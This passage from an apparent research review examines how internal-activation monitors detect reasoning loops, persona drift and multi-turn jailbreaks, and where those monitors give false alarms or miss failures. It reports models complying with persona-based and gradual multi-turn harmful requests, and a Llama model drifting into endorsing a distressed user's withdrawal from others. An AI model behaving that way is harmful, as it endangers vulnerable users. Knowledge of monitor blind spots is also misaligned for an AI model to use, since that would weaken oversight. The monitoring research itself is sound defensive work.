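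Pipis and colleagues explain the loops by arguing that a student model learns easy steps better than hard ones. Suppose the teacher model makes progress 70 percent of the time and goes back to the start 30 percent of the time, and the student can't distinguish the right next step from four others. The best it can do is give each of the five a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. Going back still has a probability of 0.30, so at temperature zero the student goes back every time. A higher temperature gets it out of the loop but doesn't teach it the right step, and its answers stay longer than the teacher's. In one real example, the researchers cut off the student's text just before the final loop and let the teacher continue. The teacher didn't get stuck, so that text alone hadn't made the loop inevitable.

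The two explanations are compatible. Errors in training can explain why a model enters a loop, and attention can explain why it has trouble getting out. Pipis and colleagues also describe repetition as a catalyst that makes the model more confident of repeating itself. The two groups disagree about the effect of model size. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, while Duan and colleagues saw no significant correlation. Yet on LoopBench the larger distilled Qwen models did loop less, on 62 percent of problems at 7 billion parameters, 56 percent at 14 billion and 50 percent at 32 billion. The newer Qwen3 models showed no such trend.

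A monitor would need less compute if it could watch just a few neurons that cause loops. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) searched for such neurons in Google's Gemma 4 models. Editing a small set of components in each model reduced the loops on new prompts and random seeds from 46 to 12 out of 384. But when they ranked neurons by their contribution to a loop, the rankings from different loops on the same prompt were barely correlated, averaging 0.06 in one model and 0.12 in another. Monitoring the whole activation is therefore probably safer.

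### A detector that adds up sentence scores

The detector of Duan and colleagues does this. It covers only statement loops, since long repeating rows of digits can be legitimate, and its step is one sentence. It averages the last-layer activations over sentence $i$ to get a vector $h_i$. A linear classifier, trained to separate loop sentences from normal ones, converts the vector into a score

$$x_i = w^\top h_i + b$$

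which is positive when the state resembles a loop. CUSUM then adds up the scores, less a reference value, and the alarm comes when the sum has stayed above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model.

The tests covered eight reasoning models at temperature zero, with at least 50 looping and 50 normal runs for each. The detector raised an alarm before the text began to repeat in 64 to 76 percent of the looping runs, and raised a false alarm in 24 to 34 percent of the normal runs. The early alarms came an average of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, or 37 to 51 sentences, before the repetition began. Dropping the requirement of several sentences in a row raised early detection to between 72 and 86 percent, but false alarms rose to between 40 and 62 percent.

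The false-alarm rates seem too high for the method as described. Duan and colleagues say they set the threshold at 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest sum in a held-out set of 50 normal runs per model. If the normal runs in the test had been like those 50, a new run would have had only about a 1 in 51 chance, or 2 percent, of exceeding even that highest sum. The calibration runs may have been shorter or easier, or the actual threshold may have been lower.

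The reference value may also be partly responsible. Duan and colleagues set it to the mean of the normal runs rather than halfway between that mean and the mean after the change. The sum then has no downward drift on normal data and can climb by chance, so the time to a false alarm grows roughly with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially. Long normal runs would be the most likely to trigger a false alarm.

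Some of the early detections are probably luck. Any alarm before the repetition counts as a success, and a detector that goes off in over a quarter of normal runs will also go off in some looping runs for reasons unrelated to the loop.

Once a loop was under way, linear classifiers told its sentences from normal ones with at least 98 percent accuracy in every model. This is an easy task because the sentences of a loop are close copies of one another. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) got similar but somewhat lower accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. Their linear classifier reads the final-layer state at the blank line after each paragraph. On a distilled 7B model, it recognized repetitive paragraphs with 88 to 94 percent accuracy in seven of eight tests and 78 percent in the eighth.

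### How many alarms would be correct

Duan and colleagues describe the false alarms as low. They are lower than without the rule about consecutive sentences, and on a test set that is half loops they do little harm, since about 73 percent of the alarms would be correct. In practice loops are rarer. Suppose that 5 percent of runs loop, that the detector catches 75 percent of these, and that it raises a false alarm on 28 percent of the rest. Then the share of alarms that are correct is

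$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.75}{0.05 \times 0.75 + 0.95 \times 0.28} = \frac{0.0375}{0.3035} \approx 0.12$$

or about one in eight. In a thousand runs, that means 37 or 38 correct alarms and 266 false ones. If only 1 percent of runs loop, fewer than 3 percent of alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at a loop rate of 5 percent, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 4 percent.

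How much this matters depends on what the alarm does. Writing a line in a log costs nothing, but interrupting 266 healthy runs might spoil a good number of answers. Duan and colleagues respond to a loop by inserting a sentence such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." They compared doing this at the early alarm with doing it after three repetitions of a sentence, and counted how many of 50 looping runs finished their reasoning within the next 4,000 tokens. The early version did better by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model, which is one to four runs. (Finishing is also no guarantee of a correct answer.)

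Predicting a loop has little advantage over waiting for three repetitions, except that it saves tokens, and waiting should cause far fewer false alarms. For plain loops, I expect most operators would be better off with the later alarm. Early warning is more useful when the first tokens of a failure already do harm, which isn't true of a repeated sentence.

### Later detectors

Zhang and colleagues also built a detector, which uses attention instead of activations. It tracks how attention divides between the prompt and the model's own output, and how similarly the model attends to words that occur in both. A small classifier uses these measurements and the length of the text to sort runs into direct answers, useful reflection, excessive reflection and loops. Its accuracy averaged 89.8 percent across five models.

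The classifier can also detect a loop early. For one type of attack, the combined probability of the two bad states passed 50 percent at token 997 on average, while the repetition started at token 2,141. With a stricter threshold of 90 percent, the alarm came at token 2,461, after the repetition had begun. These timings cover only successful attacks, so they don't include a false-alarm rate. For another attack, the probability passed 50 percent at token 75, over 900 tokens before the repetition. At that point, the classifier may have been picking up traces of the unusual prompt rather than signs of a coming loop.

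*Detection Is Not Early Warning* is the best test of early warning so far, because it uses naturally occurring loops and sets the alarm threshold in advance, so that about 5 percent of healthy answers would trigger it. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts about mathematics, code, medicine and general instructions, from three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They marked the first token of each loop and checked the test cases by hand. They criticize Duan and colleagues for tuning the threshold for detection while crediting only early alarms.

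Their linear probes read one layer at every token, without CUSUM:

| Model | Loops detected at all | First alarm before the loop | Random alarms before the loop | Median timing of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

An alarm at a random moment has some chance of falling before the loop, so the probes need to be compared with random alarms. They clearly beat chance on Apertus and Llama, which shows that the activations contain a signal, but there is hardly any on Mistral. The signal is also somewhat fragile. On prompts from two sources that the probes had not seen in training, the share of early alarms fell to 20 percent for Llama and 12 percent for Mistral.

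A larger share of alarms was correct with natural loop rates and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Between 3 and 9 percent of the test answers looped, so roughly 37 to 64 percent of the alarms were correct, counting alarms raised after the loop had begun as correct.

These results support the general claim of Duan and colleagues that activations show signs of some loops in advance, but they don't replicate the long lead. The warnings here came 137 to 172 tokens ahead, compared with 1,300 or more on LoopBench. However, the models here don't write long reasoning, their answers stop at 4,096 tokens, and the start of a loop is defined as its first cycle, before any text has repeated.

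### Monitors that read only entropy or repeated text

Monitors that need no access to activations would be simpler to run, and *Detection Is Not Early Warning* tested several at the same false-alarm rate. One averaged the output entropy over recent tokens and raised an alarm when the average was low. It detected 84 to 100 percent of the loops, but only 7 to 12 percent of its first alarms came before the loop, and the median alarm came about 500 to 960 tokens after the loop started. The two rules that measured repeated text over long windows detected at least 93 percent of the loops, with median delays of 148 to 301 tokens. None of these monitors gave early warning much more often than random alarms would have.

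The delay is unavoidable for repeated text, because nothing repeats until the second cycle. The problem with entropy is that it is low whenever the model is sure of the next token, whether the model is making progress or looping, as Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*.

They also explain why it doesn't help to check whether each chosen token was more or less probable than expected. If the software samples token $W_t$ from the model's distribution $p_t$, then on average

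$$\log p_t(W_t) = -H_t$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy. The sum $\log p_t(W_t) + H_t$ therefore averages zero at every step, in good text and bad. In a confident loop both terms are close to zero, so the monitor stays silent exactly when it ought to react.

Xu and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign of success. After each stretch of reasoning, their method makes the model write a provisional answer and measures the average entropy of its tokens. The entropy stays high while the model explores and then drops sharply. In one model, the provisional answers were correct less than 20 percent of the time before the drop and more than 60 percent afterwards. They estimated the entropy distributions before and after the drop from 100 runs, accumulated the log-likelihood ratio with CUSUM, and stopped the reasoning when the sum reached a threshold.

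Across three models and three sets of hard questions, accuracy was 63.06 percent with this method, 59.78 and 58.70 percent with two other ways of stopping early, and 64.34 percent when the models were allowed to finish. The paper reports a saving of 11.1 percent of tokens, though its own averages give 10.1 percent. Saving a tenth of the tokens while losing 1.3 points of accuracy is a reasonable trade, but it doesn't show that the monitor can detect loops. If a model kept returning to the same wrong answer, the entropy of that answer could also be low, and the method would stop the model and return the wrong answer.

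Ettifouri and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by combining entropy with repetition. Their monitor scores overlapping 64-token windows on six features, giving the most weight to rising confidence in repeated phrases. It compares each score with scores from healthy runs at the same position in the text, since normal values change as an answer gets longer, and adds up the evidence in a sum that resets like CUSUM. After an alarm, the software regenerates the text with different settings from a point before the trouble seems to have started. They call the method "CUSUM-shaped" because neighboring windows overlap and the usual guarantees don't apply.

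The model was a distilled 1.5B reasoning model, quantized (its weights were rounded to four bits to save memory). On 500 mathematics problems, each run three times, the method raised accuracy from 54.73 to 56.40 percent, a gain of 1.67 points (95 percent interval 0.47 to 2.80), using 5 percent more tokens. A control that went back at random moments gave no gain, but it intervened in only 9 percent of runs, compared with 23 percent for the monitor. On Omni-MATH, a harder benchmark, the method made almost no difference to accuracy (16.60 against 16.67 percent).

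It is hard to tell how much of the small gain came from good monitoring. In one of the three rounds, a version that checked only for repetition raised 35 alarms instead of 107 and reached nearly the same accuracy, 56.0 against 56.2 percent. Nobody had marked where the reasoning went wrong, so Ettifouri and colleagues couldn't estimate the monitor's precision, detection rate or delay.

### Loops in ordinary use

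LoopBench can't measure how often models loop in ordinary use, because its tasks were chosen for their tendency to cause loops. The same models looped on at most three of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, and most of the models used through an API didn't loop at all. LoopBench's false-alarm rates don't apply to ordinary use either, and could be too high or too low. Normal runs on LoopBench probably contain many failed attempts and restarts, so easier questions might cause fewer false alarms. Different subjects and longer answers might cause more.

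Whether loops are nearly inescapable depends partly on the sampling temperature. When Xie, Zhong and colleagues tested a distilled 7B model at temperature zero, 82 to 98 percent of the paragraphs after persistent repetition began were repetitive. At 0.6, a more usual setting, the figure was 14 percent on AIME 2025 and 43 percent on graduate-level science questions, so the model often escaped the loop without help.

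Estimates of how common loops are also depend on the definition. *Right On Q* (2026) requires about eight consecutive repetitions of a unit of text, or about 1,000 characters of stuck text, and does not count rechecking a result in new words. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counts a model as looping when it repeatedly resumes from a starting point it has already rejected. By that standard, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 38 percent of its failed attempts on AIME 2025 under ordinary sampling. By the definitions of Duan and colleagues, the same model looped on 7 percent of the same problems, counting successes as well as failures.

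Zhang and colleagues call spontaneous loops relatively rare and hard to collect, but they can be common on particular requests. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked the smallest Gemma 4 model to list the 88 constellations with thinking turned off, it looped in seven of eight attempts. In one of those, it listed Volans for every entry from 48 to 88. A text rule that flagged repeated phrases or lines detected such failures fairly well. In a hand check of 81 outputs, 88 percent of those it flagged were real loops, and it caught 82 percent of the real loops.

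The same study found a failure that this rule would miss. When allowed longer outputs, the larger Gemma models sometimes spent thousands of tokens going back over a fact they couldn't recall, phrasing it differently each time. Activation monitors should help most here, because there is little repeated text to count. *Speculative Probing* (2026) reports somewhat encouraging results for probes that detect reasoning that circles without making progress. They were right in 87 to 91.5 percent of cases on texts written by Qwen3.5-Plus and labeled by another model. The test set was again half loops, and the probes classified each text as a whole, so the results don't show how early they could have detected a loop.

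## Controlled experiments on drift over a conversation

A simple text rule that counts repetition will eventually catch a looping model, but it can miss a model that drifts out of its usual character, because that model can write new, fluent text at every turn. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an early demonstration from 2024, in which LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself and departed markedly from its assigned character within eight rounds. Later experiments test for such drift in the model's activations, most often along the Assistant Axis.

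### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, ranging from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan. For each role they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation) and combined them with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Another model checked how fully each reply played the role, and the researchers discarded the replies that failed to play it.

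The axis is the default assistant's average activation minus the average activation of the fully played roles, both taken here from the middle layer. A reply's position is the projection of its average activation onto this axis, and this value falls as the model moves away from its default character.

Any two groups of replies have some direction between their averages, so finding one doesn't show that it is important. Better evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the role vectors differ most. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters to professional ones. The default assistant lay within 3 percent of one end of that range, but somewhere in the middle on the next nine components. The axis and the first component are clearly related but not the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle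 layer.

The components were almost identical in the base version of Gemma, before assistant training, so the axis seems to come largely from the characters in ordinary text.

### Drift in simulated conversations

To test for drift, Lu and colleagues had a second model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, using five user profiles with 20 topics apiece. The model under test had no system prompt.

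In coding and writing conversations, the average position moved slightly but stayed in the normal range for the assistant. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, it moved much further away. This happened in all three models, whether GPT-5, Kimi K2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the user.

The published curves are averages over conversations, and an average can change gradually even if no single conversation does. For example, if each conversation drops suddenly by one unit at a random turn between 2 and 15, the average falls steadily by about 0.07 per turn. A monitor would need CUSUM to catch a gradual slide early, but a single reading might be enough to catch a sudden drop, and the averages don't show which is more common. Some conversations also ended before turn 15, so the set being averaged changes along the curve. Lu and colleagues plotted a turn if at least ten conversations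 had reached it, so the last points may depend on a small and unusual group.

Their transcripts do include gradual slides. In one, a simulated user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama. The model was cautious at first, later claimed a special relationship, and finally endorsed the user's withdrawal from other people. Its position on the axis slowly fell during the conversation. But the researchers chose these transcripts to illustrate the problem.

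Simulated users are another weakness. People checked that all the transcripts read naturally, but a model told to discuss one topic for 15 turns may keep pressing where a person would change the subject or leave. The experiment shows which subjects cause drift, but it can't show how often drift happens in practice.

### Following the last message

Lu and colleagues tested whether drift builds up by itself, with each reply taking the model a little further from its default, or whether the model is responding to messages that are becoming more emotional or more philosophical. They used regression to predict the model's position in each reply from a text embedding of the user message before it, across 15,000 messages. The embeddings explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in position, but only 10 percent of the variance in the change since the previous reply. They conclude that the position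 depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

That is probably right, although the 10 percent figure is only weak evidence for it. A change is the difference between two positions, and the earlier one depends on the previous message, which the regression doesn't include. Suppose the message determines 65 percent of the variance in position, the rest is random noise, and the effects of neighboring messages correlate at 0.5. The latest message should then explain about 12 percent of the variance in the change, even if nothing builds up.

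The higher figures also warrant some caution. The regression seems to pool all four kinds of conversation, so an embedding that only distinguished coding from therapy would predict position fairly well. A slower build-up within one kind of conversation could still be present. Lu and colleagues also point out that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. For example, a model that encourages a distressed user will get a different next message from one that doesn't.

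The state can also recover when the messages change. In one transcript, Qwen's position fell after the first message told it to play a dealer in inside information. Ordinary how-to questions later brought the position back into the assistant's range. Qwen had complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the reruns.

### The same question after different histories

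A cleaner test is to send the same message after different histories. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 57 long sessions donated by 29 people, mostly from programming work with the agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The researchers measured behavior rather than activations. At a chosen point, they copied the session, added an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", recorded the answer and threw the copy away so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session.

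A judge model scored each answer from 0, for a personal opinion stated outright, to 3, for the reserved style of an assistant that disclaims preferences. In the control, the same question followed meaningless filler text as long as the real session. The gap is the control score minus the score after the real session, so a positive gap means drift.

On one session with 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. These are four of them:

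| Model | After filler | After the real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

The gap can be misleading without the score after filler. Opus 4.1 had a near-zero gap, which Ding and colleagues call a pressing open question, but it scored only 0.88 after filler. It was already stating opinions freely, so it had little room to drift.

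Most of the change came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one agent step, and Sonnet 4.6 reached the same gap by step 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. The main tests gave the model a fixed window of the session, which could have hidden a slow build-up, but with the full text the gap changed by 0.01 from beginning to end (interval −0.17 to 0.18). Shuffled text from the same session and text from unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the real history did.

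So the models seem to be reacting to real working text in general, not to events specific to a long session. The shift away from the baseline lasts, so it counts as drift, but it looks more sudden than gradual. A CUSUM detector that took its normal scores from the start of the same session could miss it entirely.

That also helps explain why the drift didn't fully reset at compaction, when the software replaces the older part of a long session with a summary to free up space. A summary of coding work is still working text. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, with a 95 percent interval from −0.074 to 0.019. The average gap in these sessions was 0.165, so the interval rules out a full reset but not a partial one, since a fall of 0.074 would remove nearly half the gap.

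The size of the gap also depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average over all sessions ranged from −0.116 to 0.166 across five judges, with a combined estimate of 0.037. The ranking of the models varied less between judges. In an extension from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so newer models aren't necessarily steadier.

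Some changes were harmless, such as stating a favorite programming language, but others had practical effects. When asked for a single shell command and nothing else, four Claude models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. Newer models often did well on strict formats in both cases. A reminder of about 78 tokens brought most models' answers to the personal questions back to the assistant style. Reminders with the same structure but unrelated content also helped, though much less.

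Lu and colleagues found that coding kept Qwen 3 32B near the assistant end of the axis. Ding and colleagues found a positive gap for the same model in all 57 sessions, averaging 0.47. This apparent conflict may arise because Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding questions, which themselves draw the state towards the assistant end, while Ding and colleagues changed the subject. A monitor that reads only routine replies could therefore show a steady state and miss a change that would appear at the first personal question.

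### Position and harmful behavior

A position on the axis is useful to a safety monitor only if it helps predict what the model will do. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns by combining each role with ten harmless questions, and followed each turn with 440 harmful requests. The position in the first reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the share of second replies that were harmful, so position alone explains 15 to 27 percent of the variance. The angel and demon roles, for example, are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gives more harmful replies as the demon.

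Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful replies, so a normal reading is fairly reassuring, but an abnormal one is only weak evidence of harm. The role prompts also moved the model in a single step, so this experiment doesn't establish that a model drifting over 15 turns becomes equally dangerous.

A correlation could arise without the axis having any influence on behavior, so Lu and colleagues also changed the activations directly. With $v$ for the axis, scaled to length one, activation capping sets a floor $\tau$ under the projection and lifts any activation that falls below it:

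$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

The researchers applied capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to obtain them, without lowering the overall scores on four ability tests. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, gives the reduction as roughly 50 percent in its summary. Capping also prevented the harmful replies when the researchers reran their transcripts of drifting conversations.

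This is good evidence that the direction has a causal role. The 60 percent figure may be slightly too high, since the researchers seem to have chosen the best layers and floor on the same tests. The floor lies near the average position of ordinary assistant replies, so capping must also change many normal activations, although Anthropic describes the method as leaving most behavior untouched. These changes apparently have little effect on quality.

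Ding and colleagues got a less encouraging result with Qwen 3 32B. After real coding text, they pushed the activations back towards the assistant end at one layer. The projection recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24. They tried only four strengths of push, including zero, and didn't check that the text stayed fluent. Lu and colleagues had also found that capping needs several layers to be useful. The result doesn't refute theirs, but it shows that the projection can recover without the behavior recovering.

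### Movement between turns

A projection gives the model's current position but not how far it has moved. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, tested whether this movement helps detect conversations in which a user leads a model towards a harmful request through messages that each look harmless.

The detector takes one activation $v_t$ per user turn, at the last token before the model replies. It adds five numbers: the distance from the previous activation, the cosine similarity to it, the change in that distance since the last turn, the average distance so far, and the total path length

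$$C_t = \sum_{i=2}^{t} \lVert v_i - v_{i-1} \rVert$$

A classifier made of decision trees then scores each turn, and one high score is enough to flag the conversation.

On 797 synthetic conversations, the movement features raised the detection rate in Gemma 3 27B from 76.2 to 93.8 percent, with a false-positive rate of 3.5 percent. The comparison held the score threshold fixed but not the false-positive rate, so part of the gain may come from raising more alarms overall.

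Movement features alone did not reliably separate attacks from normal conversations. In a larger mixed test, probes that used only the five movement features caught 87 to 93 percent of attacks but also flagged 57 to 74 percent of normal conversations. A simple limit on path length caught nearly every attack but flagged 29 to 62 percent of normal conversations. The internal state also moves during normal conversations, and the classifier needs the raw activation to distinguish this harmless movement from movement during an attack.

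Kulkarni removed the turn number from the features because it gave the classifier a misleading clue about length. But dividing the path length by the average distance gives exactly $t - 1$, so the classifier can still recover the turn number. This could partly explain why the probes caught 31 to 42 percent of attacks in real chats of more than 20 turns, compared with 53 to 58 percent in those of up to ten turns.

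The experiment also shows that a monitor trained on simulated conversations can fail on real ones. Probes trained only on synthetic data flagged 97 to 99 percent of normal real chats. Kulkarni then added 1,200 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chats, and 300 from another benchmark to the training data. The false-positive rate fell to between 2 and 4 percent, and the probes detected 85 to 89 percent of attacks.

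The improvement is real but smaller than it looks, because the second set of rates comes from a test that mixes real and synthetic conversations. On real chats alone, the false-positive rate was 5 to 7 percent and the detection rate was 52 to 58 percent. The overall rates also don't match the rates for each source. For Qwen 2.5 32B, weighting each source's false-positive rate by its number of normal conversations gives 4.6 percent, not the reported 2.4 percent. If ten of every thousand real chats were attacks, this probe would raise five or six correct alarms and more than fifty false ones.

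The labels mattered as much as the data. When Kulkarni labeled every turn of an attack conversation as an attack, the probes flagged 50 to 59 percent of normal synthetic conversations, presumably because the opening turns of an attack are as harmless as those of any other conversation. Labeling harmless turns, steering turns and overt requests separately cut the rate to between 0.5 and 2 percent. With these labels, the probes flagged 22 to 26 percent of attacks before the first overt request. In a second set of conversations with a longer lead-up, they flagged 66 to 83 percent before that request, by an average of 1.2 to 1.6 turns.

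Some of the movement may come from changes of subject. Kulkarni included normal conversations about sensitive fields such as security, but left normal conversations with the same topic shifts to future work. The probed models read transcripts that other models had written. In live use, a model's own replies would affect its later states, and could correct the drift or increase it.

### One baseline for every conversation

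The Assistant Axis measures every conversation against one default character, but normal positions differ a lot between conversations. In *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI*, researchers simulated 2,940 conversations between Gemma 2 27B and users with contrasting styles, such as ironic and diplomatic ones. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* reports that the model adopted the user's style without any instruction to do so. The differences between styles were 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations. Two bell curves that are 3.4 standard deviations apart overlap by only about 9 percent. (Real users are less consistent than a model told to be ironic throughout, so the effect on them is probably smaller.)

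Even when the users had no assigned style, topic category explained 53 to 64 percent of the variance in position. Creative writing and politics, for example, lay at opposite ends of a scale from agreeable to antagonistic. A fixed threshold on that scale would therefore flag a change of subject as drift, as a fixed baseline on text embeddings does.

A monitor could instead predict the position from the latest message and track only the difference between the predicted and actual positions. If messages explain 53 to 77 percent of the variance, the remaining spread is about half to two-thirds of the original, and CUSUM would detect a given shift in a quarter to half the time it needs with the raw position. But the correction would also hide any drift that the user's messages cause, which seems to be most of the drift. A monitor most needs to catch this drift when the user is distressed. Keeping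 both readings therefore makes sense, with the raw position used to detect danger and the corrected one to detect unexplained change.

A probe built on a model's default assistant character may become less reliable when the model drifts away from that character. Researchers usually extract the direction for a trait, such as assertiveness, while the model is in its default character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* repeats the extraction under other personas and gets noticeably different directions, and the accuracy of probes also varies. A companion app with its own persona would therefore need a new baseline and possibly new probes.

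The axis may also measure more than character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, without treating it as the unique direction of the assistant. In that study, researchers strengthened or weakened individual sparse-autoencoder features that switch a model between assistant replies and storytelling. This also moved the model's state along the scale, even for some features that were almost never active in ordinary assistant replies. A low reading could therefore mean only that the model is telling a story.

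### Showing drift to users

Readings of a model's internal state could be useful to ordinary users as well as operators. The randomized trial in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* tested whether users understand a chatbot better when they can see these readings. The 246 participants each had two ten-minute conversations with Llama-3.1-8B. In the second, one group saw no display, another saw a chart of the model's traits calculated once from the system prompt, and a third saw a chart that changed at every turn and included each trait's history.

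The display covered six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. The researchers calculated a direction for each trait from pairs of opposite system prompts. They then projected the activation at the last token of the user's message onto each direction, which gives a score before the model starts to reply. In a check using system prompts that requested a trait at levels from 1 to 10, the scores followed the requested level closely, with an R² of at least 0.90. The check did not cover traits that emerge during a conversation.

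After chatting, participants rated the six traits, and the researchers measured how far the ratings were from the average activation scores. Without a display, the typical error was 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, and chatting slightly increased it. Either display reduced the error by 0.36 standard deviations. The changing display reduced the error by 0.32 more than the fixed one, but had no significant advantage when the researchers compared the ratings with the scores at the last turn. Participants without a display became more confident that they could predict the model, but no more accurate.

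The main problem is that the display showed the same scores that counted as the correct answers. The researchers argue that participants still had to combine many readings into one judgment. That is true, but people who just trusted the display would also have done better. One participant ignored it, read the replies and gave the model the highest possible rating for empathy. This counted as a large error because the activation score had been negative at every turn. But the replies read as supportive, and the participant may have been right. To settle this, the researchers would need independent ratings of the replies, or a test of whether the display helps people avoid harm.

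The display also had a weakness as a drift detector. After every turn, it highlighted whichever trait had changed most since the previous turn. Some trait always changes most, so the highlight appeared even when nothing important had happened. A trait that moved slowly in one direction might never be highlighted.

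## Direct inspection of models that repeat the same layers

To track drift in a conversation, researchers have to choose a direction in activation space and argue about what it measures. Looped language models can be read more directly because their output head, which turns a state into scores for the next token, works after every pass through the repeated block. Researchers can therefore watch both the state and the answer develop from pass to pass.

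### How a looped model works

An ordinary transformer with 24 layers uses each layer once per token. Ouro-1.4B, a looped model from ByteDance, also has 24 layers but goes through all of them four times, so each token gets 96 layers of computation from the weights of 24. The aim is to let a small model do more reasoning without writing it out.

Designs differ in how the prompt reaches the later iterations. In a carry loop, the prompt enters once, as the starting state, and each iteration receives only the result of the previous one:

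$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t)$$

In a re-read loop, a few ordinary layers first convert the prompt into an embedding $e$, which every iteration receives again:

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, e)$$

A re-read loop starts from random noise, and its developers vary the number of iterations during training, so the model learns to reach the same prediction from any starting point. It also gets a fresh copy of the prompt at each pass, whereas the state of a carry loop holds the only copy, which noise can destroy.

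The eight models in the October 2026 study by Olszowiec and colleagues include both kinds:

| Model | Design | Layers in the loop | Iterations in training | Iterations in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, two versions | carry | 24 | 4 | 6 |
| Ouro-2.6B, two versions | carry | 48 | 4 | 6 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | carry | 25 | up to 20 | 20 |
| Parcae-1.3B | re-read | 8 | 8 on average | 8 |
| Rec-OLMo | re-read | 6 | 16 on average | 16 |
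| Huginn (3.5B) | re-read | 4 | 32 on average | 16 |

The second version of each Ouro model, called Thinking, has extra training in written reasoning.

Getting an intermediate prediction from an ordinary transformer requires feeding a middle layer's state to an output head that was not trained on such states. In a looped model, every iteration ends at the same layer as the final one, so the output head can decode the state after each iteration. This works best at depths covered in training, which for Ouro excludes the fifth and sixth iterations. Decoding states from inside the block is less reliable. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded Huginn's states at different points within the loop and found inconsistent results, with little evidence of a hidden chain of thought.

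### Whether the state settles

The settling test of Olszowiec and colleagues requires a model's late steps to be less than a quarter as long as its early ones. By this test, the three re-read models settled on 98 to 100 percent of tokens. LoopUS settled on all tokens, probably because a gate smooths its state. The 2.6B Ouro model settled on 93 to 96 percent, but the 1.4B model settled on only 10 to 19 percent. Reasoning training raised the smaller model's share to between 40 and 62 percent.

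The limit of a quarter is the default in the researchers' code, but its exact value makes little difference. In six of the models the late steps were 3 to 15 percent as long as the early ones, and in Ouro-1.4B they were about half as long. Only Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, at 28 to 30 percent, was close to the limit.

A token can also pass without approaching a fixed point. For example, if the steps all go in the same direction and have lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the ratio of late to early steps over 16 iterations is 0.17. The token passes, but with enough iterations the state would move arbitrarily far from where it started.

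Something like this seems to happen in Ouro. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four models for 128 iterations and measured how far each earlier state lay from the last one. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama converged quickly. Ouro-1.4B kept moving, even though its steps became small. (Its training used only four iterations, so this says little about normal use.)

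The state also keeps changing from layer to layer after the block converges. Blayney and colleagues show that once the whole block reaches a fixed point, each layer has its own fixed point, and these usually differ. The state then follows the same closed path on every pass. A monitor that compared successive layers would detect a cycle even in a healthy model, so it should compare each layer only with the same layer one iteration earlier.

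Supplying the prompt again at each iteration seems to be a major reason why the re-read models settle. Blayney and colleagues built untrained 12-layer models with several types of normalization (the rescaling of the state between layers). With re-reading, most types converged, although Ouro's did not. Without it, none did. A simplified version of the update helps to explain this:

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e$$

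Re-reading allows all the eigenvalues of $A$ to have magnitude below 1. Without it, $A$ is the identity matrix, so this part of the update never removes a deviation.

They then trained small Parcae models with at most 16 iterations, setting the size of $A$ directly. At 0.25, the models predicted text equally well far beyond 16 iterations. At 1.0, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond 16 iterations. This is strong evidence that the size of $A$ caused the difference, since the models differed in little else.

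### When the answer settles

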